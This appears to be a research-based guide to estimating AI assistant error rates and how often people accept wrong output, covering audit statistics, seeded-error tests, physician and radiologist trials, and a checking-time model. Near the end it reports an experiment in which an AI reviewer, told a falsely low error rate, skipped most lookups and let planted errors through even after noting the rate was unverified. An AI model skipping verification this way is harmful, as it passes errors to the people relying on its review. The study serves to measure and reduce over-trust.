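The ranking of the tools can reverse depending on which errors are counted. Gemini did worst overall, with a significant issue in 76% of its answers, mostly because of its sourcing. But excluding misquotations, 14% of its answers had significant factual inaccuracies, the lowest share of the four tools. ChatGPT had the highest, at 20%. A company that needs traceable sources might choose a different assistant than a company that only needs correct facts.

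The results also depended on which questions were asked. Leaving sourcing aside, 9% of the answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup had a significant issue, compared with 48% of the answers about whether Trump was starting a trade war.

These rates are for the free assistants of mid-2025, and ChatGPT had a new default model by the time the report appeared that October. Polskie Badania Czytelnictwa, a Polish readership research organisation, presented a replication in January 2026. Markowska (2026), in *Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC*, describes the results as close to those from other countries.

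An organisation should write down its own standard for what counts as an error, with examples, before it starts counting. The list of error types in EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants Toolkit* (2025) is a useful start, since it covers out-of-date facts, altered quotations and omitted details as well as invented content. In replies to customers, an out-of-date refund policy matters, but a missing citation may not. Medical researchers also grade errors by how badly they could harm a patient.

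### Auditing a sample

Published error rates rarely fit an organisation's own tasks, so the organisation needs to check a random sample of its tool's outputs. Someone who knows the subject should compare each output, as it was before any staff corrections, with the written standard. If the sample includes staff corrections, the audit measures the rate of errors left after staff checks, which is p × a, and multiplying by a again would count the staff's checking twice.

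The organisation should sample each class of use separately. In the earlier example with 95,000 routine and 5,000 high-stakes outputs, a random sample of 400 would include only about 20 high-stakes ones. If two of those 20 were wrong, the estimated error rate would be 10%, but the 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with the sample) would run from about 1% to 32%.

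Auditing 200 outputs from each class gives a better estimate for the high-stakes ones. When a sample contains more than a handful of errors, a simple formula for the interval is

p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where n is the number of outputs in the sample. With 20 errors in 200 high-stakes outputs, the interval is about 6% to 14%. Six errors in 200 routine outputs give about 1% to 6%, using an exact method that works better for small counts. With the acceptance and impact figures from that example, the monthly loss lies between about £120,000 and £280,000 for high-stakes outputs, and between about £4,000 and £24,000 for routine ones. Any further auditing should therefore go to the high-stakes class.

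Weighting each class's error rate by the class's real volume gives a rate of 3.35% over all the company's outputs. Simply pooling the two samples would overstate the rate, giving 26 errors in 400, or 6.5%.

Halving the width of an interval takes about four times as many audits, and the interval accounts only for random sampling error. For Oumi's 1,609 overviews, it extends about 1.4 percentage points either side of 91%. Adding a thousand more SimpleQA questions would narrow the interval but would not make the sample more representative of real searches.

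### When the audit finds no errors

If auditors check 100 outputs and find nothing wrong, the best guess is a low error rate, but it would be a mistake to enter zero in the model. With a true error rate of p, the chance that n outputs in a row are all correct is (1 − p)^n. The upper 95% limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

For small p, the solution is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 100 clean audits the error rate could still be as high as 3%, and after 300 it could be as high as 1%. In the high-stakes class, a rate of 3% would mean a loss of £60,000 a month.

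Under this rule, ruling out rare errors takes a large sample. To show that fewer than one output in a thousand contains a serious error, auditors need to check about 3,000 outputs and find no serious errors. If they find one, the upper limit on the error rate rises to about 4.7/n, and they would need about 4,700 outputs to support the same claim. Audits of this size become important if an organisation wants to stop reviewing outputs altogether.

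### When auditors disagree

In the EBU study, the share of answers with a significant issue ranged from 26% to 67% across 23 sets of ratings, one for each broadcaster and language. Each set had around 120 answers, so if the sets differed only by chance, most would fall between about 36% and 54%. The assistants may have performed worse in some languages, but according to the report, the journalists probably also applied the scale differently, despite written and video briefings. Project teams rechecked the significant issues that journalists had reported, which helps to remove false alarms but is less likely to reveal errors that a journalist missed.

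Having two people audit the same outputs independently reveals both problems. Suppose each flags 10 of 200 outputs, but only five outputs are on both lists. Although they agree on 95% of the outputs, they agree on only five of the 15 that either of them flagged.

If all 15 are real errors, the overlap also lets us estimate how many both auditors missed. The second auditor found five of the first one's 10 errors, which suggests that she finds about half of all errors. Since she found 10, there are probably about 20 in total, which would make the error rate 10%. Either auditor alone would have reported 5%. This estimate assumes that the auditors miss errors independently. If some errors are hard for everybody to see, the true number is higher.

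AI judges can check far more outputs than people can, but they make mistakes too. If a judge wrongly flags a share f of the correct outputs and misses a share m of the wrong ones, the error rate follows from the share s that it flags:

p = (s − f) / (1 − f − m)

If a judge flags 9% of outputs, and it wrongly flags 3% of correct outputs (f) and misses 10% of errors (m), the true error rate is about 7%. False alarms distort the estimate most when errors are rare, because nearly all the outputs are then correct and could be wrongly flagged.

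People have to measure f and m by hand, and the samples are often small. Webb reports that Oumi's support checker gave no false positives and about 3% false negatives on 25 overviews with correct answers. By the rule of three, zero in 25 is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 12%. But 3% can't be a share of 25 overviews, since one overview is 4%, so Oumi probably counted claims. With about three claims per overview, the upper limit on the false-positive rate would be about 4% at best.

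### Measuring again after an update

An error rate applies only to the version of the tool that was tested, and the vendor may replace that version without asking. Oumi compared the two Gemini versions on 158 questions for which it had usable overviews from both rounds. Wrong answers fell from 11% to 6%, but the share of overviews that were both correct and fully supported by their sources fell from 52% to 38%. The fall in wrong answers is a net change of only about eight questions, which could be chance if several answers also changed from right to wrong. The fall in correct, fully supported overviews is a net change of about 22, which is less likely to be chance.

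Error rates from two studies are harder to compare when the questions differ. In the BBC's own ratings, the share of answers with significant issues fell from 51% in its first study, which used responses from December 2024, to 37% in the EBU study six months later. With 362 and 237 answers, the drop is too large to be explained by sampling error alone. But the organisers had to choose the later questions further in advance, so fewer were likely to concern fast-moving stories, which assistants handle badly. The BBC also used paid versions of three of the four assistants in the first study and free versions in the second.

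An organisation can separate changes in the tool from changes in its use by rerunning a fixed set of its own tasks after every update. It should run each task several times, because the same Google search can produce a right answer and then a wrong one seconds later. It also needs to sample current outputs, since staff who trust a better model may start giving it harder work.

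## Estimating how often wrong output is accepted

Once an organisation knows how often its tool is wrong, it needs to estimate how many of the wrong outputs people use. Published figures on how people treat AI output vary widely, partly because they measure different things.

### Four shares that are easy to confuse

In the customer-service example, 4% of the drafts are wrong, staff leave 80% of the correct drafts and 50% of the wrong ones unchecked, and a check finds 70% of errors. If they send every correct draft, four different percentages describe the same office:

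| What the company counts | Share | Place in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts sent as the tool wrote them, out of all drafts | 98.6% | None |
| Drafts that nobody checks, out of all drafts | 79% | None, but easily mistaken for u |
| Wrong drafts sent, out of all wrong drafts | 65% | a |
| Errors missed, out of the wrong drafts that somebody checks | 30% | 1 − d |

The correct expected loss is £104,000 a month, based on a, the share of wrong drafts that are accepted. Replacing a with the last figure would give £48,000, and replacing it with the first, the 98.6% overall acceptance rate, would give about £158,000. The overall rate is high mainly because most of the drafts are right, so the company can infer almost nothing about a from seeing that rate on a software dashboard.

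Experimenters usually report the third share. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), a study of second opinions in AI-assisted decisions, defines over-reliance as the chance that people rely on the AI when it is incorrect. To measure this, experimenters need to know which outputs are wrong, and the easiest way is to introduce the errors deliberately.

### Puzzles with a faulty assistant

The claim that people follow wrong AI advice 79.8% of the time comes from a preprint by Shaw and Nave (2026), *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, which covers three preregistered experiments with 1,372 participants in total. Participants answered seven questions adapted from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. A typical question is how long 100 machines would take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5. The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the correct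 answer is 5 minutes.

Participants with access to AI could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each question. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the assistant. Those with the assistant opened the chat on 53% of the questions it was instructed to answer wrongly, and when they did, they gave its wrong answer 79.8% of the time.

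The figure therefore rests on 238 people, although *The Flattening*, a student prize essay (Hatmi, 2026), attributes it to the full sample of 1,372. Across all three experiments, the share was 73.2%. Both figures are estimates of *a* if *N* counts only the answers people asked for. If *N* counted every question on which the assistant was available, *a* would be only about 42% in the first experiment, because people often left the chat closed.

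| First experiment | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Working alone | 45.8% |
| Assistant set to be right | 71.0% |
| Assistant set to be wrong | 31.5% |

Wrong advice lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points compared with working alone. If the advice mattered only when people opened the chat, it lowered accuracy on those questions by about 27 points. That is much less than the 79.8% of the assistant's errors that people accepted, because many people would have chosen the tempting wrong answer without help. The 27 points are therefore closer to the harm the assistant added. Across both kinds of question, people with the assistant got about 51% right, slightly more than people working alone, even though the assistant was wrong half the time.

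Shaw and Nave call the behaviour "cognitive surrender", meaning the adoption of AI output with minimal scrutiny. But they inferred it from the answers and did not observe whether anyone checked. A participant who worked through the puzzle and reached the same wrong answer counts as having surrendered, so the result cannot be split into u and d. Over the three experiments, people rejected the assistant's error but still answered wrongly in 7.1% of cases, which brings the share of wrong final answers to about 80%.

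The third experiment tested whether people would follow fewer wrong answers if they had a reason to be careful. Half of its 450 participants earned $0.20 and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They followed 58% of the wrong answers, compared with 80% in the control group, and slightly more of the correct ones. Because they received both money and feedback, it's unclear which of the two helped. Office workers rarely receive feedback after every task. The second experiment found no reliable effect of a 30-second time limit on how often people followed wrong answers (72% with the limit and 75% without).

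People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its errors. Access to the assistant made people more confident, and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave caution that the puzzles test only one kind of thinking and that each participant used the assistant in a single session. An employee who drafts refunds can look up the order, has more to lose from a mistake, and uses a tool that is wrong far less than half the time. The first two differences probably reduce a at work, and the third probably increases it.

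### Physicians and wrong suggestions

Professionals working in their own field also follow wrong suggestions. The preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in summer 2025, in which 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations, and about 70% did, according to NEJM Clinician. For half the physicians, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases.

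Physicians given unaltered recommendations scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those given recommendations with errors scored 73.3%, a difference of 14 percentage points after statistical adjustment. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 90.5% and 76.1% of cases respectively, an adjusted difference of 18 points. If these averages cover all six cases and the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the drop in those three was about twice as large.

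None of these figures is an estimate of a, because the trial reported how good the diagnoses were, not how often physicians adopted the planted error. It also had no group working without AI, so part of the difference may come from losing correct advice rather than following wrong advice. The sample was small too. The results cover 44 physicians, while the registered protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, lists 50 as enrolled.

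*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a second trial, with 72 AI-trained physicians and ChatGPT-5.1. The researchers again planted errors in three of six cases, this time for all the physicians. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and a colour-coded reliability rating for each case, derived from three other models. That half scored 7.6 points higher than the rest (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). So acceptance probably depends on how an organisation presents the output as well as on who reads it, and an estimate made with one interface may not hold for another.

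Dratsch and colleagues came closer to measuring *a* in an experiment on mammograms. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings, suggestion right | Correct ratings, suggestion wrong |
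|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers gave a wrong rating about 80% of the time and very experienced readers about 55%. These figures are upper limits on a, because some wrong ratings may not have matched the suggestion. Every reader had to look at the image and rate it, so the problem was probably poor detection more than a failure to check at all. If all of them did check, d was at least 20% for the inexperienced readers and 45% for the very experienced ones, and not much higher if most wrong ratings matched the suggestion. The example company's 70% would then be optimistic for a task this hard, though a refund amount is easier to verify than a mammogram.

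Evidence from actual consultations is more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial, compared the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help with the notes of those who did not. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart, which the researchers take as evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's text. This suggests that physicians accepted only a small share of all outputs word for word. It does not show what they did when the chatbot was wrong, because the comparison did not separate wrong output from right output.

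### How seeing errors changes use

The worked example assumed that staff check less when a tool makes fewer mistakes. A preregistered experiment, reported in the conference paper *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026), gives indirect support for this. In it, 577 American adults watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams. Each group saw one, three or five failures, on either the simplest or the most complex diagrams. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and win $0.50 if it produced the right diagram.

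The average bid was $0.27 after one error, $0.24 after three and $0.21 after five, which confirmed the first hypothesis. But the bids fell by only 6 cents. They should have fallen by about 20, because a participant who expected the tool to succeed nine times in ten should bid about $0.45, and one who expected it to succeed half the time should bid $0.25. Some participants may have doubted their own ability to write a good prompt, which would explain low bids after a single error, but the result still suggests that people adjust too little to errors.

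Three of the other predictions failed:

- Errors on easy diagrams did not reduce bids significantly more than errors on hard ones. The averages were $0.23 and $0.25.
- The effect of difficulty was not larger among people who had seen several errors.
- The researchers expected errors on easy diagrams to reduce bids at least as much as two additional errors on hard ones, allowing a margin of 5 cents. The comparison of one easy error with three hard ones narrowly missed statistical significance.

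The prediction did hold in the same comparison between three easy errors and five hard ones, but this only weakly supports an effect of difficulty. Two additional errors lowered bids by only 2 or 3 cents, so with a 5-cent margin the prediction could hold even if difficulty made no difference. An exploratory analysis found that errors on easy diagrams did lower the bids of people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, but only in the groups that saw five errors.

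These bids measure willingness to use a tool, which affects N. They don't measure a, because participants didn't see their own results until the experiment was over and so had nothing to accept or reject. A person may use a tool less after seeing it fail and still accept whatever it produces when they do use it.

### Reading surveys of checking

Surveys cover far more people and real work, but they rely on people's accounts of what they do. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG, reports a survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, including more than 32,000 workers. The fieldwork ran from November 2024 to January 2025, according to the University of Melbourne's *Global study reveals trust of AI remains a critical challenge*. Melbourne Business School's *Media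 and Events* page reports that 58% of employees intentionally use AI at work.

The New Times' *Global study reveals trust of AI remains critical challenge* gives the most quoted results, which are that 66% of people rely on AI output without evaluating its accuracy and 56% make mistakes in their work because of AI. The 66% is a share of people, not of outputs. Assuming everyone uses AI equally often and the other 34% always check, about 3% of all outputs go unchecked if the 66% skip the check on one output in twenty, and about 63% if they skip it on nineteen in twenty.

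The claim that many companies check 20% or less of their AI output comes from a McKinsey survey. IDM's *McKinsey Finds Workforce Fears Overblown as AI Implementation Grows* reports that 27% of respondents at organisations that use generative AI said employees review all of its content before use, and a similar share said employees check 20% or less. Each respondent was estimating for a whole organisation.

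Even an accurate answer of 20% would not be enough to determine u. Staff at the example company check only 21% of all drafts and leave 79% unchecked, yet u there is 50%.

Accounting Today's *Humans*, a trade-press article that repeats the McKinsey figures, also reports accounting professor David Wood's impression that 95% of the AI errors he has seen happened because someone copied the output without reviewing it. This is a share of escaped errors, which is higher than u because checking removes many errors before anyone else sees them. At the example company, 2,000 of the 2,600 escaped errors (77%) went unchecked, although u is only 50%.

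Self-reports can make checking look more common than it is. Employees may not want to admit skipping a check that company policy requires, or they may count a quick read as a review. Managers may also not know that their staff use AI. In a survey by the accounting firm EisnerAmper, cited in Accounting Today, 22.4% of professionals said they get permission before using AI and 21.7% said they do not.

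Self-reports can also make checking look rarer than it is. Someone who once accepted a chatbot's restaurant suggestion can truthfully report relying on AI without evaluating it, even if they verify every figure in a client's accounts. A person who notices an error because it conflicts with something they already know may not think of that as checking.

A more basic problem with using surveys to measure missed errors is that people can report only the mistakes they later discovered. The 56% who say that AI caused mistakes in their work therefore exclude everyone who never found out. Some of the 56% may also blame AI for their own mistakes.

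### Rare errors are easier to miss

The detection probability also depends on how common errors are. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) asked volunteers to look for tools among other objects on a screen, a task modelled on luggage screening. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when one image in a hundred did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. One reason for it is that people who rarely find anything stop looking sooner.

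| Images with a target | Targets per 1,000 images | Share missed | Targets missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 7% | 35 |
| 10% | 100 | 16% | 16 |
| 1% | 10 | 30% | 3 |

The last column shows that the total number of missed targets still fell as targets became rarer. Similarly, a more accurate AI tool can let fewer errors through even if reviewers catch a smaller share of its errors. If the example company halved its error rate to 2% and d fell from 70% to 60%, a would rise from 65% to 70%. The loss would then be £56,000, compared with £52,000 if d had stayed at 70%.

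This effect is separate from a decision to check less often, which may be reasonable when errors are rare. The volunteers had to search every image and still missed more. A company that makes review compulsory can therefore reduce u to zero and still have a lower d than it hoped. But finding a tool in a picture differs from comparing a letter with an order record, so the 30% is not a suitable figure for a model of office work.

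The effect also makes experiments with planted errors harder to apply. The assistant in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, as were the altered recommendations in the physician trials, and 30% of the later mammogram suggestions were wrong. People are likely to catch a smaller share of the errors when only 4% of outputs are wrong, so this effect by itself would make estimates of a from such experiments too low.

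### Seeding known errors

An organisation can measure *a*, the share of wrong outputs that its staff accept, by seeding: mixing outputs with known errors into its normal work and counting how many of them staff use. If it relied on natural errors instead, at an error rate of 4% auditors would have to examine about 5,000 drafts to find 200 wrong ones.

The best seeds are real mistakes that auditors found in earlier outputs. If there are too few, someone who knows the work can add errors to correct drafts in a mix similar to the audit's, including omissions as well as wrong figures. Each class of use needs its own seeds, because people may check a high-stakes claim and a routine reply very differently.

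The seeded drafts should reach staff through the usual software at the usual time of day. The system must hold each one after the employee presses "send", so that no customer receives a false refund. Simulated cases are safer in a hospital, where someone might act on a wrong dose before any system could intervene. Staff should know that the organisation runs such tests, but not which drafts are seeds. It is better to report results for whole teams, because people who fear punishment may try to beat the test.

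For each seed, the organisation records whether the employee checked the draft and whether they corrected the error. Opening the order record before sending can serve as a sign of a check. Suppose the company places 200 seeds, with these results:

| | Seeds | Error corrected | Sent with the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| No sign of a check | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Signs of a check | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Total | 200 | 70 | 130 |

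The estimates are 50% for u, 70% for d and 65% for a. The confidence-interval formula used for error rates gives a range of about 58% to 72% for a, and so an expected loss of about £93,000 to £115,000 a month if the other inputs are right. Someone may open the order record without reading it, which would make the estimates of u and d wrong. This wouldn't affect the estimate of a, which depends only on how many seeds staff sent.

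Too many seeds would distort the result by making errors less rare. Two hundred seeds among 100,000 drafts raise the share of wrong drafts from 4% to about 4.2%. But a team that produces 500 drafts a month gets only about 20 natural errors, so 20 seeds would nearly double the number. The team would have to spread its seeds over many months, and the tool or the staff's habits could change during that time.

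Staff who know about the seeding may also check more carefully, which is welcome, but the measured a then applies only while the programme continues. Artificial errors can be easier to spot than natural ones, which makes the estimate of a too low, or harder to spot, which makes it too high. To test for this, the company can take the wrong drafts found in its ordinary audits and count how many of them staff sent. If they sent 10 out of 16, the 95% confidence interval for a would run from about 35% to 85%, which is precise enough to reveal a large bias in the seeding result but not a small one.

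Neither method covers errors that the auditors cannot recognise. If the company's record of its refund policy is out of date, the auditor and the employee will both compare the draft with the same wrong document and pass it.

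## How much checking pays and what over-trust costs

A seeding result may no longer hold once the tool improves, because people have less reason to check output that is rarely wrong. The customer-service example relied on a guess that the unchecked share would rise from 50% to 80% if the error rate halved. A model of how long checking is worthwhile can replace that guess with a calculation. Because the model describes what a well-informed person should do, an organisation can also use it as a standard for its staff's behaviour.

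Lijo (2026) develops such a model in the preprint *Counting the Bandages*. Lijo is an independent researcher and prepared the paper with substantial help from the AI model Claude. The core of the model comes from search theory, the mathematics of looking for a target in limited time, which Koopman set out in a 1946 report for the US Navy.

### The best checking time

An employee receives a draft that contains an error with probability p, and compares it with the sources for t minutes. If there is an error, finding it takes κ (kappa) minutes on average. Koopman's theory assumes that a steady search is equally likely to succeed in every minute, however long it has already lasted. The detection probability after t minutes is then

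d = 1 − exp(−t/κ)

where exp(−t/κ) is the chance of not yet having found the error. If κ is 5 minutes, a check of five minutes finds 63% of errors, ten minutes 86% and fifteen minutes 95%. Each further five minutes finds 63% of whatever is left.

An error that the employee finds costs R minutes to repair. One that escapes costs L minutes, so impact is in working time here instead of money. The expected cost of a draft, after the tool has produced it, is

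t + p × (d × R + (1 − d) × L)

A longer check raises the first term and lowers the second. At any point in the check, one more minute saves about

p × (L − R)/κ × exp(−t/κ)

minutes of later cost, and it is worth spending if this is more than one minute. The saving is largest at the start, when the exponential term is 1. Checking therefore pays only if p(L − R)/κ is above 1, which means that the error rate has to be above

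p† = κ / (L − R)

This is the break-even error rate. For a tool that errs more often, the employee should stop when the next minute would save exactly one minute, which happens after

t* = κ ln(p / p†)

minutes, where ln is the natural logarithm. A check of this length misses a share p†/p of the errors. Multiplying by p gives the share of all drafts that still contain an error, and the result is p†, whatever the tool's error rate was.

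Every draft gets the same check in this model, so the unchecked share u is zero above the break-even rate and 100% below it. Acceptance, a, is p†/p above the break-even rate and 1 below it. Lijo's example uses κ = 5, R = 10 and L = 600 for an error that takes ten hours to fix. The break-even rate is then 5/590, or about 0.85%.

| Error rate (p) | Best checking time | Acceptance of errors (a) | Escaped errors per 1,000 drafts | Total cost per draft |
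|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 15.8 min | 4% | 8.5 | 22.8 min |
| 10% | 12.3 min | 8% | 8.5 | 18.3 min |
| 4% | 7.8 min | 21% | 8.5 | 13.2 min |
| 2% | 4.3 min | 42% | 8.5 | 9.5 min |
| 1% | 0.8 min | 85% | 8.5 | 5.9 min |
| 0.5% | 0 min | 100% | 5 | 3.0 min |

The last column adds up checking, repairs and the cost of escaped errors.

### What a better tool changes

Between error rates of 20% and 1%, a better tool makes the work faster but no more accurate, because the employee checks less as the tool improves. The work becomes more accurate only once the error rate falls below p†, where the employee has already stopped checking and can't cut back further.

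The time saved depends on the ratio of the old error rate to the new one. Going from 10% to 1% saves κ ln 10, or about 11.5 minutes a draft. If errors are serious enough that p† is below 0.1%, going from 1% to 0.1% saves another 11.5 minutes. Accuracy rises by nine percentage points in the first case but only 0.9 in the second.

For the customer-service company, suppose an hour of staff time costs £24, so a £40 error is equivalent to 100 minutes of staff time. If κ and R are both 2 minutes, p† is about 2%. With the original tool, which is wrong 4% of the time, the best check lasts about 80 seconds and misses 51% of the errors, or about 2,040 a month. With the better tool, which is wrong 2% of the time, staff should stop checking, and all 2,000 errors escape. The monthly cost of escaped errors falls only slightly, from about £81,600 to £80,000. The company mainly gains by saving about 2,240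 hours of checking a month, worth about £54,000, which an estimate of expected loss would not include.

Above the break-even rate, higher stakes also barely raise the expected loss from escaped errors. That loss is p† × L per draft, which is only slightly more than κ minutes as long as the loss from one escaped error is far greater than the time a repair takes. It is 5.1 minutes in the ten-hour example. If an escaped error meant a loss of a hundred hours, the employee would check for longer, a tenth as many errors would escape, and the expected loss would still be about 5 minutes per draft.

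Easier checking reduces both the errors and the total cost. Suppose the tool links every figure to its source, which halves κ to 2.5 minutes. The break-even rate falls to 0.42% and half as many errors escape. At an error rate of 4%, the best check gets shorter, from 7.8 to 5.6 minutes. At 1%, it gets longer, from 0.8 to 2.1 minutes, because checking was barely worth the time before and is now more worthwhile.

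### The cost of over-trust

So far we have assumed that the employee knows the true error rate. An employee over-trusts the tool when they believe it errs less often than it does. If they believe the rate is p/m instead of p, the checking time that seems best to them is κ ln m minutes shorter, and the share of drafts with escaped errors rises from p† to m × p†.

Each additional escape costs L − R more than a repair would have. There are (m − 1) × p† of them per draft, and because p† equals κ/(L − R), they cost (m − 1)κ minutes. Subtracting the checking time saved gives the net cost of over-trust per draft:

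κ(m − 1 − ln m)

The table uses κ = 5.

| Over-trust factor (m) | Checking time saved | Extra cost of escaped errors | Net loss per draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5 min | 5 min | 1.5 min |
| 3 | 5.5 min | 10 min | 4.5 min |
| 5 | 8.0 min | 20 min | 12.0 min |
| 10 | 11.5 min | 45 min | 33.5 min |

Misjudging a tool's error rate by a factor of two causes little loss, but the loss grows quickly with larger misjudgments. If a tool is wrong 20% of the time, an employee who believes the rate is 2% checks for 4.3 minutes instead of 15.8 and lets through 85 errors per thousand drafts instead of 8.5.

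The formula applies only if the employee still does some checking, which at m = 10 requires a true error rate above 8.5%. Below that, the over-trusting employee doesn't check at all, and the loss is smaller because there are fewer errors to miss. At an error rate of 4%, the loss is about 11 minutes.

Trusting a tool too little loses less time than trusting it too much. An employee who thinks the tool errs ten times more often than it does spends an extra 11.5 minutes checking but prevents some errors, so the net loss is 7 minutes. An organisation that is unsure of its tool's error rate should therefore assume a rate towards the high end of its estimate when it tells staff how much to check.

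A manager who measures only working time will see over-trust as a gain. Lijo imagines two analysts who receive the same AI draft of a brief that takes 90 minutes to write by hand. One checks it, corrects two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving both wrong figures in the brief for someone else to find.

People sometimes work faster but less accurately with AI. Lijo cites an experiment in which management consultants worked on a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI were right 84.5% of the time and took 37.7 minutes on average. Those with GPT-4 were right 70.6% of the time and took 30.9 minutes, and those who also received an overview of how to write prompts were right 60.0% of the time and took 26.2 minutes. Over-trust could explain this, but so could low stakes, since consultants who lose little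 from a wrong answer have little reason to check, even if they know how reliable the tool is. Lijo concedes that the published results cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Where the formulas fail

The exact results depend on five assumptions: a draft contains at most one error that matters, every minute of checking is equally productive, repairs always work, the employee counts the full cost of a missed error, and the employee decides in advance how long to check.

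The second assumption is doubtful for most documents. A reader may find the obvious errors in the first minutes and the rest slowly, or may need several minutes to understand the document before finding any. Lijo modelled each case with a detection curve from the Weibull family, a common generalisation of the exponential. With both curves, the best checking time no longer followed the logarithm of the error rate, and the share of drafts with escaped errors was no longer constant. The low-prevalence effect suggests a similar problem, since κ may rise when errors become rare.

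The assumption also fails for short documents. If a brief contains nine figures, an employee can look up all nine and can catch every error.

The fifth assumption matters less. In practice an employee who finds the one error will probably stop looking. The rule then becomes to continue until the chance that an error remains has fallen to p†. The share of drafts with an escaped error is

p† × (1 − p) / (1 − p†)

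which is 0.84% for a tool that is wrong 2% of the time, 0.77% at 10% and 0.60% at 30%. More accurate tools now let slightly more errors through, as long as they are not yet good enough to leave unchecked.

The direction of the effect of over-trust does not depend on the shape of the detection curve. If people choose how long to check by weighing the cost of checking against the errors they expect, a lower believed error rate never leads to more checking, and less checking can't find more errors. Lijo proves this in general. In 12 numerical comparisons with the two other curves, over-trust made the work faster and worse in 11 and changed nothing in one. The figure of 33.5 minutes, however, requires the exponential curve.

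### A test on AI reviewers

Lijo also ran an experiment in which AI models checked drafts written by other AI models in 540 sessions. Each draft was a brief with nine figures from three companies' quarterly reports, all filed after the models' training data ended. Some drafts contained one planted error, such as a figure from the wrong quarter or the wrong company. The reviewer, Claude Sonnet 5.5, could look up one line of a company's accounts at a time. In its prompt, each lookup counted as 3 minutes and each error that got through counted as 600. Checking all nine lines therefore counted as 27 minutes and was worth doing if more than 4.5% of the drafts contained an error.

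In 120 of the reviews, the prompt stated the true error rate. The average number of lookups rose with that rate, as the theory predicts, mostly because more reviews covered all nine lines. In 96% of these reviews, the reviewer looked up either every line or none. At a 2% error rate, three-quarters of the reviews involved no lookups. About half covered every line at 5%, and all did at 10% and above.

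A partial check would have had some value. The reviewer caught 32% of planted errors with a budget of one lookup, 48% with three and all of them with nine. Early lookups found more errors on average than later ones, broadly as the exponential formula predicts, although the evidence for that curve over a straight line was slight.

To test over-trust, Lijo had a model review 40 drafts, 30% of which contained an error, under different prompts. When the prompt gave the true error rate, the model checked every draft and no errors remained. When the prompt gave a rate of 3%, the model checked nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and nine briefs (22.5%) still had a wrong figure. These nine were among the 12 drafts that contained an error, so acceptance (a) was 75%. Based on the time values in the prompt, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but added 135 minutes later.

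The reviewer model corrected the brief whenever it looked up a line that exposed a planted error. The errors it missed therefore came from looking up fewer lines, and better detection skills would not have prevented them. Warning the model to treat the stated 3% error rate as unverified made little difference, and seven of the 40 briefs still contained a wrong figure. In 26 of the 40 reviews, the model noted that the rate was unverified and then looked nothing up.

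The experiment provides no direct evidence about people. The reviewer's prompt listed the prices, and it usually did the arithmetic. At a stated error rate of 3%, below the break-even of 4.5%, checking nothing was the right choice given those prices. An office worker rarely knows the error rate or the cost of a mistake, gets tired, and may never hear about an error that escaped. A lookup also takes a person time and effort, while the reviewer's three minutes existed only in the prompt.

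The results are limited even as evidence about AI reviewers, because they come from one model, one kind of task and 40 drafts per condition. The 95% confidence interval for the 22.5-point difference runs from 10 to 35 points. All the errors were planted, since the AI drafter made none of its own in 140 briefs. Lijo fixed the hypotheses before the main run but did not register them externally. The results are still useful to companies that use one model to check another, because they show that an optimistic figure in the reviewer's prompt can lead it to skip the check.

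### When the person checking doesn't bear the loss

The fourth assumption, that the employee counts all the time lost to an escaped error, is perhaps the least realistic. In Lijo's example, an error leads to 600 minutes of lost time. If most of that falls on another department and the employee counts only 60 minutes, the break-even error rate rises from 0.85% to 10%. The employee then has no reason to check a tool that is wrong 4% of the time, even if they know its true error rate.

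*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) models this conflict of interest. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI tool and accept the result unchecked, or give it to the tool and check the result. Workers differ in how well they find the tool's errors and in how much effort the task takes them by hand. They know how reliable the tool is and choose the option that suits them best, but their employer gains more from a success and loses more from a failure than they do.

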